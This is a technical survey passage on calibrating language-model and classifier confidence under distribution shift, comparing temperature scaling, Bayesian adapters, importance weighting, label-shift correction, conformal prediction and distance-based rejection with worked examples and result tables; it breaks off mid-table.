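A Bayesian adapter learns a probability distribution over A, B or both instead of a single value for each entry. To make a prediction, it draws N adapters from this distribution and averages their probabilities:

P(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ P(y | x, W₀, Aₙ, Bₙ)

Averaging over sampled adapters should help under shift for the same reason an ensemble does. Many adapters fit the source labels about equally well but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. The main limitation is that every sampled adapter uses the same W₀, so the average cannot capture uncertainty about what the model learned before fine-tuning.

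*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions. BLoB learns an average and a spread for each entry of A during training. ScalaBL does the same for only a handful of numbers per layer. TFB adds as much random noise to a finished adapter as it can without losing accuracy on source data. The table shows the ECE of Qwen3-8B on new questions from the source. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, and Winogrande has sentences to complete with one of two options. The last two columns are for the smallest and largest of four Winogrande training sets.

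| Method | OpenBookQA | Winogrande, smallest | Winogrande, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.056 | 0.264 | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.132 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.057 | 0.252 | 0.052 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.152 | 0.023 |

With little training data, the Bayesian adapters were far better calibrated than an ordinary adapter, but so was an ordinary adapter with temperature scaling, which needed only one pass through the model per answer instead of ten. The ensemble hardly helped, perhaps because its members shared a base model and made the same mistakes. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that a developer who mainly wants a calibrated classifier will find it simpler to collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

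In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from another Bayesian adapter, which cut ECE by up to 84% while using about 1.2 times the usual training resources. In Samplawski and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, temperature scaling alone cut ECE by 74%, from 0.100 to 0.026, on a set of science exam questions.

There is less evidence on how these adapters perform under distribution shift. Researchers usually train them on OpenBookQA and test them on other science questions or on MMLU. Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test, since the answers depend mostly on what the model knew before fine-tuning. They instead added noise to medical images and measured how uncertain the model was when it answered wrongly. Models with ordinary adapters stayed confident under heavy noise, while those with Bayesian adapters became much less confident, but temperature scaling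 was again competitive. However, this measure would also favour a model that was uncertain about everything.

Making only the last layer Bayesian takes less computation. Ovadia and colleagues found that this did worse than the unadjusted network on distorted images. Results for the last-layer method on the true-false statements and tweets appear below with the rejection tests.

### Unfamiliar MMLU subjects

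Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, used the MMLU test to compare the standard remedies with their own method, CogCalib. It builds on their finding that confidence outruns accuracy when a model trains on material it already knows. During training, CogCalib treats an answer as known if its log loss is below a threshold, which it updates regularly. For known answers it adds a penalty on high confidence to the training loss:

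loss = ordinary loss + α · penalty, if the answer is known

loss = ordinary loss, if it is not

The penalty can be standard label smoothing, a variant that acts only on logit gaps above a margin, or an entropy term that favours more even probabilities. Training with any of these adds no computation when the system is used.

Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on MMLU questions about business, culture, history and psychology. The temperature was fitted on OpenBookQA alone. The second column of figures below is the average ECE over the four subjects.

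| Method | OpenBookQA | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| Dropout, four passes | 0.091 | 0.169 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| CogCalib, label smoothing | 0.025 | 0.117 |
| CogCalib, margin smoothing | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| CogCalib, entropy penalty | 0.073 | 0.058 |

The dropout row shows results for an approximate Bayesian method that randomly switches off parts of the network in each pass and averages the results. This method reduced the error on the MMLU subjects by less than 3 points.

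Every method lowered calibration error on the target data, but the four standard ones did not adjust confidence to the new subjects. From OpenBookQA to MMLU, their ECE rose by 8 to 10 points while their accuracy fell by 6 to 10. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have stayed about the same or risen slightly. The ensemble's ECE rose the most because its accuracy fell the most.

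CogCalib's best result probably has a similar explanation. With the entropy penalty, calibration error was higher on the source than on the target, which is unusual. The model was probably underconfident on OpenBookQA, and its accuracy on the harder MMLU questions fell towards the confidence it already had. A developer who knows that the target will be harder may want an underconfident model, but on an easier target the same model would be even more underconfident.

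The choice of which answers to penalise mattered. When Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to all training answers, or to a random selection of the same size, accuracy fell and overall results were worse than with CogCalib. This supports CogCalib as a fine-tuning method, but not specifically as a remedy for distribution shift.

### From VitaminC to FEVER

Dixit and Pandey tested whether calibration transfers from one fact-checking dataset to another. Their system, R2VC, searches Wikipedia and has a language model write 16 candidate verdicts for each claim. A second model scores each verdict by whether the evidence supports it. The final confidence comes from a logistic regression on seven inputs, including the language model's average token probability, the second model's score and the share of candidates that agree. This is Platt scaling with several inputs instead of one. Dixit and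 Pandey fitted the regression on 10,000 VitaminC examples and applied it unchanged to FEVER.

With the regression, the ECE on FEVER fell from 0.031 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.161 to 0.083. That would be a strong result for a method that uses no target labels, but there are several reasons for caution.

First, FEVER was not a wholly new target. The paper describes no component trained directly on FEVER, but VitaminC contains pairs made from FEVER. Dixit and Pandey used 419,613 VitaminC pairs, about 94,000 more than the dataset has from real Wikipedia revisions, so at least that many must come from the FEVER-based part. They trained the language model on VitaminC too, and the paper mentions no step to remove claims that also appear in the test data.

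The regression also changes the verdicts, because the system answers "uncertain" when confidence is below 0.60, and this counts as FEVER's "not enough information" label. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 84.7% with the regression, so the two ECE values describe different sets of answers. Some of the improvement in ECE may come from better verdicts rather than better calibrated confidence in the same verdicts.

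Some of the published numbers also conflict. On VitaminC, an accuracy of 99.78% and an ECE of 0.0077 imply an average confidence of at least 0.990. The Brier score can then be at most about 0.012, or 0.024 if it covers all labels, but the paper gives 0.073. For FEVER, the main table gives a Brier score of 0.083, but an appendix gives 0.10 for the same system.

In a check of 250 errors, confidence was highest on those caused by retrieval, typically when the system had found a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. Fitting the regression better would not remove this limit, because the regression mostly measures how well the verdict matches the evidence found, as the reader's confidence did in the earlier retrieval tests.

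### Labels that people dispute

Temperature scaling also assumes that each calibration example has one correct label. That label is often a majority vote, which hides any disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 people say a passage supports a claim and 40 say it doesn't. A classifier that answers "supported" counts as right. If the calibration set held only such claims, fitting would push the classifier's confidence towards 1, when it should be 0.60 to match the people's judgements.

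*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) measures how much worse calibration is when only labelled source data is used. Its language tests use ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements for each of a set of ambiguous sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the spread of judgements on half of the ambiguous pairs. Dogah then compared the two on the other half, using a Brier score that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions of human judgements.

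The temperature fitted to single labels did worse than the one fitted to human judgements in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on the SNLI pairs, the Brier score was 0.206 with the single-label temperature and 0.156 with the other. The average difference was 0.079 on text but only 0.003 on images, where people rarely disagreed. On text, the temperature fitted to human judgements was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the single-label one.

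Disagreement is probably not the only cause. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous examples, so the single-label temperature was also applied to harder inputs. In five of the six language tests, the higher temperature also lowered the ECE against the majority labels. For the smallest model on the MNLI pairs, the ECE fell from 0.241 to 0.041. Part of the difference therefore comes from the familiar problem of a source temperature that is too low for a harder target.

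Developers can correct for the disagreement itself without any target data. They can ask several people to label each calibration example and fit the temperature to the proportions qᵢₖ who chose each label:

loss(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ ln pₖ(xᵢ)

This is most useful for sentiment and for claims with partial evidence, where careful readers can disagree. It would not have helped with HellaSwag or the unfamiliar MMLU subjects, where the models were overconfident because they made more mistakes.

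## Correcting for the shift with data from the target

Developers can apply all the remedies above before seeing any target data. Often they can also get some information about the target, such as a batch of unlabelled inputs, an estimate of how common each class is, or correct labels for a few dozen examples. Each kind of information allows a different correction, and each correction assumes that something has stayed the same.

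| Information available | Correction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled target inputs | weight the source examples, or retrain with a consistency loss | the right label for a given input has not changed |
| Class frequencies in the target, known or estimated | rescale the probability of each class | inputs within each class look the same |
| Labels from several sources, and unlabelled target inputs | predict a temperature | the target resembles some of the sources |
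| A few dozen target labels | fit a new temperature | the labelled examples are a random sample |

### Weighting the source examples

Importance weighting counts each source example in proportion to how common such inputs are in the target. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Under covariate shift, a weighted average over labelled source examples estimates the ordinary average over the target. The developer can therefore fit a temperature for the target by minimising

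loss(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · ln p(correct label of example i)

In the earlier example, the share of claims about dates fell from 50% to 10% and the share about statistics rose from 50% to 90%, so the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. At a score of 0.8, the weighted accuracy on the source is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.70 = 0.72

This is the correct value for the target, though every label comes from the source.

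For real text the ratio is unknown, but a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs can estimate it:

w(x) = [ P(target | x) / P(source | x) ] · (number of source inputs / number of target inputs)

With 5,000 source claims and 1,000 target claims, a claim that gets a probability of 0.25 for "target" has a weight of (0.25 / 0.75) × 5 = 1.67.

The method breaks down when the two distributions barely overlap, because a few source examples then get almost all the weight. A common measure of how much data is left is the effective sample size:

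n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose 990 of 1,000 source claims have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90. The effective sample size is about 12, so one wrong label among those ten could change the fitted temperature greatly. If the target contains inputs with no counterpart in the source, no source examples can be weighted to represent them. This problem is likely with text, since a classifier can distinguish tweets from film reviews by length alone.

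Weighting also can't correct for causes of the shift that the text does not show. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that standard adjustments account only for shifts a model can detect in the text. The date of a claim is often missing from the text. The claim about British membership of the European Union has the same wording in 2019 and 2021, so it gets the same weight in both years.

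### Training for consistent accuracy

Dong and colleagues avoid density ratios by training the classifier towards their expectation consistency condition, under which accuracy at each confidence level is the same in source and target. They group inputs into confidence bins and add this term to the ordinary training loss:

loss = Σⱼ (share of target inputs in bin j) · | ĉ_source,j − ĉ_target,j |

Here ĉ is the average chance that an answer in the bin is right, as estimated by the extra output layer described earlier. Minimising the term makes the network give source and target inputs the same confidence when it is about equally likely to get them right.

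The hardest digit test used two collections of handwritten digits as the source and photographed house numbers as the target. The table shows the target ECE in per cent. "Weighted" is TransCal, which uses importance weighting, and the last column gives the ECE after calibration with target labels.

| Network | Unadjusted | Source temperature | Weighted | Consistency loss | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
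| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

The consistency loss removed roughly half to two thirds of the error, while importance weighting removed little or none. Another method, which uses density ratios but trains for unfavourable cases, came close to the consistency loss, with errors of 23.7%, 40.1% and 42.0%. When either handwritten collection was the target, the consistency loss left an error of 5% to 9%.

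These are large improvements, but an ECE of 21.5% is still far too high for anyone who relies on the scores. The tests on real data used only images, and the method requires retraining the network, which many users of language models cannot do.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates the confidence of language models that reason before answering, using agreement between answers instead of labels. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. One version of the method that relied on token probabilities did well without a shift, but was worse than the raw probabilities when the mathematics dataset changed. Since the method needs no labels, a developer could also run it on the target questions.

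### Correcting for class frequencies

Under label shift, the developer needs only the class frequencies. If p(y) is the frequency of class y in the source and q(y) its frequency in the target, the corrected probability is

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum. With two classes, this is the Bayes correction from the first section.

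If q(y) is unknown, an algorithm that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002 can estimate it from unlabelled target inputs. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the missing labels and estimating the class frequencies. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the steps:

1. Start with the source frequencies as the estimate of q(y).
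2. Correct the probabilities of every target input using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities for each class to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the fact checker from the label-shift example gives "true" one of three scores. It gives 0.8 to 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones, 0.2 to 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and 0.5 to the other half of each group. If 200 of 1,000 target claims are true, 160 claims score 0.8, 500 score 0.5 and 340 score 0.2. The algorithm can use these counts but not the labels.

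In the first round, the estimate still equals the source frequency of 0.5, so the correction changes nothing. The average probability of "true" is

0.160 × 0.8 + 0.500 × 0.5 + 0.340 × 0.2 = 0.446

The new estimate of q(true) is 0.446, so the second round multiplies the odds of every score by 0.446 / 0.554, or 0.805. The odds for a score of 0.8 fall from 4 to 3.22, which is a probability of 0.76.

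| Original score for "true" | Target claims | Round 1 | Round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 340 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Average, the new q(true) | 1,000 | 0.446 | 0.402 | 0.200 |

The estimate is 0.25 after ten rounds and eventually settles at the true value of 0.20. Progress is slow because half the claims have uninformative scores, but each round takes very little computation.

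The algorithm needs probabilities that are calibrated for each class on the source. If half the source claims are true but the average score for "true" is 0.55, the first round estimates the share of true claims as 0.55 even when nothing has shifted. Temperature scaling does not reliably remove this bias. In tests on images, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* found that average predictions still differed from the class frequencies after temperature scaling. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, which also adds a fitted constant to each class's logit, reduced the difference significantly.

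Other estimators do not need calibrated probabilities. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) lists several, including one that works from the classifier's error rates. Suppose a checker answers "true" for 70% of true source claims and 20% of false ones. If it answers "true" for 30% of target claims, and q is the share of target claims that are true, then 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.3, so q = 0.2. The paper uses such estimates to reweight source examples by class, and then estimates the target calibration error without target labels.

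Both approaches can do harm if the shift is of another kind. For example, a retriever might start missing evidence, so that the checker answers "false" more often. The algorithm would then estimate a higher share of false claims and raise the confidence in "false" further.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) identifies another failure, which occurs when an earlier step narrows the list of possible labels and drops the right one. That label then has a probability of zero, and no change of class frequencies can restore it. In a simulation, the EM estimate got steadily worse as the right label was dropped more often.

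The study's design is also useful for testers. It draws 50 sets of class proportions, resamples the test set to match each one, and compares each result with a control resampled in the same way at the original proportions. Resampling itself raises the measured ECE, and without the control some of that rise would look like an effect of the shift.

### Predicting a temperature for a new domain

If a developer has labels from several sources, the differences between them can show how the best temperature depends on the input. In 2022, Yu, Bates and colleagues, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, proposed three steps:

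1. Fit a separate temperature on each labelled domain.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the network's internal features for an input.
3. Use the regression to choose a temperature for each new input.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on image domains they had not used for calibration. For a ResNet-50 on microscope images of cells, the average ECE was 26.2% without adjustment, 13.8% with one temperature for all domains, and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. For a ResNet-50 on photographs of landmarks, predicted temperatures reduced the average ECE only from 10.8% with one temperature to 9.8%. They expect the method to work when the new domain is close to one of the labelled domains or a mixture of them.

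*Thermometer* applies the idea to language models. A small network ψ takes the model's internal features φ(x) for a prompt and predicts a temperature. The temperature for a new task is the average prediction over its N unlabelled prompts:

T = (1/N) Σᵢ ψ(φ(xᵢ))

The small network learns from all the labelled tasks at once to output temperatures that minimise log loss. One temperature per task worked slightly better than one per question.

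In the earlier test that held out one MMLU subject at a time, Llama-2-Chat had an average ECE of 0.078 with *Thermometer*, compared with 0.119 with a temperature fitted on the other subjects and 0.062 with one fitted on labels from the held-out subject. Using unlabelled questions therefore closed about 70% of the ECE gap between the other two methods. The Brier scores differed much less, at 0.162, 0.166 and 0.161 in the same order. *Thermometer* lowered the ECE on all 57 subjects and made the model only about 0.5% slower.

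The result depends on having many related tasks. Performance improved sharply between five and ten training subjects, then more slowly up to 56. On questions with free-form answers, with six training datasets, *Thermometer* had an ECE of 0.065, barely better than the 0.071 for a single pooled temperature and well above the 0.029 possible with target labels. On the more varied BIG-bench tasks, *Thermometer* and the pooled temperature performed too similarly to distinguish for this model.

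*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) trains a second model to predict a curve instead of a temperature. The curve gives the accuracy of answers with confidence above each possible threshold, and the second model infers it for a new mix of subjects from a few example questions. Thresholds taken from the predicted curve met targets of 85%, 90% and 95% accuracy more often than thresholds computed directly from the labels of those few examples. They also did better than averages over known subjects in every setting except the 95% target for LLaMA-65B on MMLU.

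### A few labels from the target

Fitting one temperature takes few labels, and a short calculation shows roughly how many. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives the information that one labelled answer gives about the temperature. For two classes, it is the average of

p(1 − p) · [ln(p / (1 − p))]²

where p is the calibrated confidence. If every answer has a confidence of 0.9, this is 0.43. With m labels, the relative standard error of the temperature is then about 1 / √(0.43m), and the resulting standard error of the confidence is √(0.9 × 0.1 / m).

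| Target labels | Typical error in the temperature | Typical error in the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 9 points |
| 30 | 28% | 5 points |
| 100 | 15% | 3 points |
| 400 | 8% | 1.5 points |

Thirty labels are therefore enough to correct overconfidence of 20 points but not of 3 points. *The Verification Tax* also states that rare errors make the temperature easier to estimate, but under its formula this holds only up to about 92% accuracy. At 99%, each label gives half as much information as at 90%.

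On MMLU, *Thermometer* calibrated better than an ordinary temperature fitted on fewer than about 30 target labels, but worse than one fitted on more. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) fitted temperatures for an image classifier and measured an ECE of 0.024 with 250 labels and 0.011 with 5,000.

With more labels, a more flexible adjustment can do better. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) grouped questions by type and number of options and fitted each group separately. With temperature scaling, the average ECE was 0.089 with 10 labels per group and 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 with 320. More labels helped temperature scaling little because a single number could not correct the remaining errors.

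The labelled examples must be a random sample of the target. If the developer labels only the claims that look suspicious, the temperature will suit only those claims. The developer also needs a separate, usually much larger, set of examples to check the result.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input and promises that the set will contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, applied the split version to MMLU. For an error rate α, it works as follows:

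1. For each of n calibration questions, compute the score s = 1 − p(right answer).
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new question, include every option whose value of 1 − p is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a question's four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

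The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of a new question is then equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, since poor ones only make the sets larger. But the 90% is an average, so coverage can be, for example, 98% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones.

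Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. Coverage was about 90% when they calibrated and tested on the same subject, but about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. Coverage changed less between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) tested six newer models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, and found large differences in accuracy across MMLU's subjects, so questions from one subject are a poor substitute for questions from another.

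Even without a shift, the prediction sets were often too large to be useful. At 90% coverage, they contained an average of 2.4 of the four options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic. Coverage also varies by chance when the calibration set is small, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points between random draws of 50 calibration questions.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Under covariate shift, the density ratio can restore the guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction gives calibration score i the weight

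w(xᵢ) / [ Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x) ]

where x is the new question. The rest of the weight goes to an infinite score, which stands for the unknown score of the new question. The threshold is the value below which 90% of the total weight lies.

If the infinite score has more than 10% of the weight, the threshold is infinite and the set includes every option. For example, if the calibration weights sum to 1,000 and the new question has a weight of 150, the infinite score gets 13% of the total. Such a set always contains the right answer but doesn't narrow down the options.

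Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, make two changes to avoid this. First, they convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and estimate the density ratio from the embeddings. Second, they replace the new question's weight with the largest weight of any calibration question.

Their algorithm weights calibration questions by how much they resemble a whole batch of target prompts, and it uses one threshold for all target questions, although they describe the method as weighting calibration questions by their closeness to the test prompt.

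The second change helps most when a single new question has an extreme weight. In the earlier example with ten heavily weighted claims, the infinite score would have 90 / (999 + 90), or 8%, of the total weight. The threshold would be finite but would exclude only the highest 2% of the weight, so the sets would still be large.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models, including Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen models, on MMLU questions with six options. They calibrated on one of 17 subject groups and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With standard conformal prediction, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell below 90% on more than half of them. The weighted method raised every model's median coverage and left far fewer pairs with low coverage.

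The sets also got larger. Lin and colleagues plot the sizes instead of giving averages in the text, and call the increase "modest" for all models. They also varied the weight of the infinite score. Raising it above their default enlarged the sets quickly with little gain in coverage, while lowering it made coverage too low under large shifts.

They argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage rose most in the pairs where it had been lowest. This evidence is not conclusive, since enlarging every set would also raise coverage most where many right answers were missing. A stronger test would enlarge the standard sets to the same average size as the method's sets and compare coverage.

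The method now guarantees only 90% minus a penalty for how much the scores differ between the calibration questions and the target. Computing that penalty would require target labels.

Other versions suit other kinds of shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) assumes that the target is a new mixture of domains already in the source. *CoFact* keeps updating the density ratio as the inputs change and uses it to control false statements in generated text. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues first look for inputs that violate exchangeability.

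### Estimating accuracy without target labels

An estimate of target accuracy shows whether average confidence is too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source answers above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target answers above the same threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

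Suppose a checker is right on 85% of source claims, and 85% of its source scores are above 0.62. If 70% of its target scores are above 0.62, its estimated accuracy on the target is 70%. If its average confidence there is 0.82, it is probably about 12 points overconfident. In tests mostly on images, estimates made this way were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

A second model can also judge the answers, but its mistakes need correcting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an estimate that uses the judge's error rates:

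accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 66% of all target answers, the estimated accuracy is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. In simulations, this estimate stayed unbiased when accuracy differed between the calibration and test data. However, the judge's error rates must be the same on both, which is doubtful if the target is also harder for the judge.

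No method of this kind works for every shift. The fact checker in the comparison of five measures gave each score as often on the target as on the source, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Any accuracy estimate based only on how often each score occurs would have stayed at 78%. Afrin and Shihab prove that the problem is general.

A small labelled sample can reveal such a failure. With 100 randomly chosen claims from that target, the developer would measure an accuracy of about 62%, give or take 10 points, which is clearly below 78%.

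## Rejecting inputs unlike the training data

The corrections in the previous section all use some information about the target. A developer who has none can still have the classifier compare each new input with its training examples and decline to answer if none are similar. This comparison adds information that the logits lack. The fact checker in the first section gave a score of 0.8 to both claims about dates and claims about statistics, so no rescaling could separate them. But if it also made more mistakes on statistics in training, then more of the training examples close to a new claim about statistics will be ones it got wrong.

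### Two simple distance scores

Before a network computes its logits, it turns the input into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have vectors close together, so an input's distance from the training data's vectors is a rough measure of how unlike that data it is.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new vector to the closest training vector. Using a more distant neighbour, such as the tenth closest, makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. The developer picks a cut-off, such as the distance that 95% of calibration examples stay below, and the system rejects any input with a higher score.

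The Mahalanobis score uses the distance from the average vector μₖ of each class k, and allows for how widely the training vectors spread in each direction:

Dₖ(x) = √( (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ) )

h is the new hidden vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors around their class averages. The score is the smallest Dₖ. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average in only the first number has D = 5, which is very unusual, while an input 5 units away in only the second has D = 0.5, which is ordinary.

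The Mahalanobis score needs only the class averages and one matrix, but it assumes that each class forms a single cluster. If the supported claims formed two clusters, one about films and one about athletes, their average would fall in the empty space between them, and an input there would be scored as typical. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem, but the system has to store every training vector. Neither score depends on whether the classifier was right about the nearby examples. The scores also aren't probabilities, so the developer still has to combine whichever one they use with a confidence score.

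### Similarity, distance and magnitude

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, the source of several test sets described above, proposes replacing softmax with a formula, SDM, that combines all of this information in one score. The language model's weights stay fixed. A small trained layer compresses the model's hidden vector (6,144 numbers for Phi-3.5) into 1,000 numbers and computes new logits z from them. All distances in SDM are between these shorter vectors.

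To compute the similarity q, the system sorts the training examples by their distance from the new input. Starting from the nearest, it counts the examples that the classifier got right and whose label matches its prediction for the new input. It stops at the first example that fails either test. For example, suppose the classifier predicts "true", the three nearest training examples are true statements that it classified correctly, and the fourth is a false statement. Then q = 3.

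The distance d ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the input is closer to the training data. The system measures how far the new input is from its nearest training example. For each class, it then calculates the share of calibration examples that are farther from their own nearest training example. The smallest of these shares is d. For example, if 60% of the true calibration statements and 50% of the false ones are farther away than the input, d = 0.5. If the input is farther away than every calibration example in at least one class, d = 0.

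The score for label i is then

SDMᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

Because (2 + q)^(d·z) equals exp(z · d · ln(2 + q)), this is a softmax with a separate temperature for every input:

T = 1 / (d · ln(2 + q))

The table shows the effect on logits of 0 and 3.

| q | d | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax | – | 1.0 | 0.953 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
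| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 14 | 0.55 |
| any | 0 | infinite | 0.50 |

An input with 50 matching neighbours at a typical distance gets a higher confidence than softmax would give it. An input with the same logits but far from the data, with no matching neighbours, gets a score close to an even split between the classes.

Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of ReLU networks approaches 1 far from the training data. SDM avoids this problem because d reaches 0 there. But distance is measured between the compressed vectors, not the texts. If the network ignores the word "not", a negated claim's vector will be very close to the original's, q and d will both be high, and the wrong verdict will get a high score.

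The formula can also give too high a score when q and d are moderate. With q = 3 and d = 0.5, a logit gap of 3.7 is enough for a score of 0.95. Schmaltz (2026), in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following*, acknowledges that the raw SDM score can still be overconfident if q and d are low to moderate and an unusual input produces extreme logits. The full method therefore applies a second test before accepting an answer.

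### Searching for a reliable region

The second test restricts answers to a region in which the calibration examples of every class did well. It starts by lowering q for inputs with an uncertain SDM score:

q′ = min( q, (2 + q)^SDM )

where SDM is the score of the predicted label. With q = 50, a score of 0.997 leaves q′ at 50, while a score of 0.60 lowers it to 10.7. If q is 0, so is q′. For a target of 95%, the search then works as follows:

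1. List the calibration examples with q′ above 0, and take the lowest q′ as the first cut-off.
2. Keep the examples at or above the cut-off and group them by true class.
3. For each class, find the threshold that 95% of its examples reach with their SDM score for the right label.
4. If the threshold is at least 0.95 in every class, stop. Otherwise, raise the cut-off to the next q′ and go back to step 2.

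The system answers a new input if the input's q′ reaches the cut-off and its SDM score reaches the threshold for the predicted class. If no cut-off passes, the system rejects every input.

Step 3 applies conformal prediction separately to each class. Schmaltz trained the layer ten times on different random splits and kept the version with the lowest loss on its calibration set. The usual guarantee does not fully hold, because the examples that set the thresholds were also used to choose the layer.

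The search produces strict cut-offs. For film reviews, the cut-off was 52.2 with Phi-3.5 and 63.0 with Mixtral, so both systems would reject the input above with q = 50 and a score of 0.997. For the harder true-or-false statements, the cut-off was 95.0 with Phi-3.5, so at least 95 neighbours in a row must match.

With Mixtral, no cut-off met the 95% target for the statements. A threshold of 0.95 on the SDM score alone would have admitted 73% of the calibration statements, with about 95% or more right in each class. Lowering the target to 94% produced a cut-off of 134.0 and a region containing 46% of the calibration statements. Developers can expect such jumps, but they can see before deployment if the search fails to find a cut-off, because it uses only calibration data.

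*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* describes the region as fairly robust to label shift because each class has its own threshold. This holds for accuracy within each true class, but accuracy among claims given the same verdict still depends on the class proportions. For example, if the system is right on 95% of each class and 10% of the admitted claims are true, its verdict "true" is right only 68% of the time.

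### Reviews, tweets and statements at a 95% target

The main comparison used two models that are now old, Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral (47 billion). "Prompted" methods use the model's own probabilities for Yes and No, while "trained" methods add a layer of the same size as the SDM layer. Softmax, temperature scaling and the Bayesian last layer admitted an answer if its confidence was at least 0.95. The conformal methods admitted an answer if the prediction set, built for 95% coverage, contained exactly one label.

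Each cell shows the percentage of admitted answers that were right, then the percentage admitted. The reviews come from the source distribution, while the tweets and statements are shifted.

| Method | Phi-3.5, reviews | Phi-3.5, tweets | Phi-3.5, statements | Mixtral, reviews | Mixtral, tweets | Mixtral, statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, prompted | 93 / 98 | 78 / 96 | 84 / 97 | 93 / 100 | 68 / 99 | 73 / 100 |
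| Temperature scaling, prompted | 95 / 90 | 84 / 79 | 88 / 76 | 94 / 98 | 71 / 90 | 75 / 93 |
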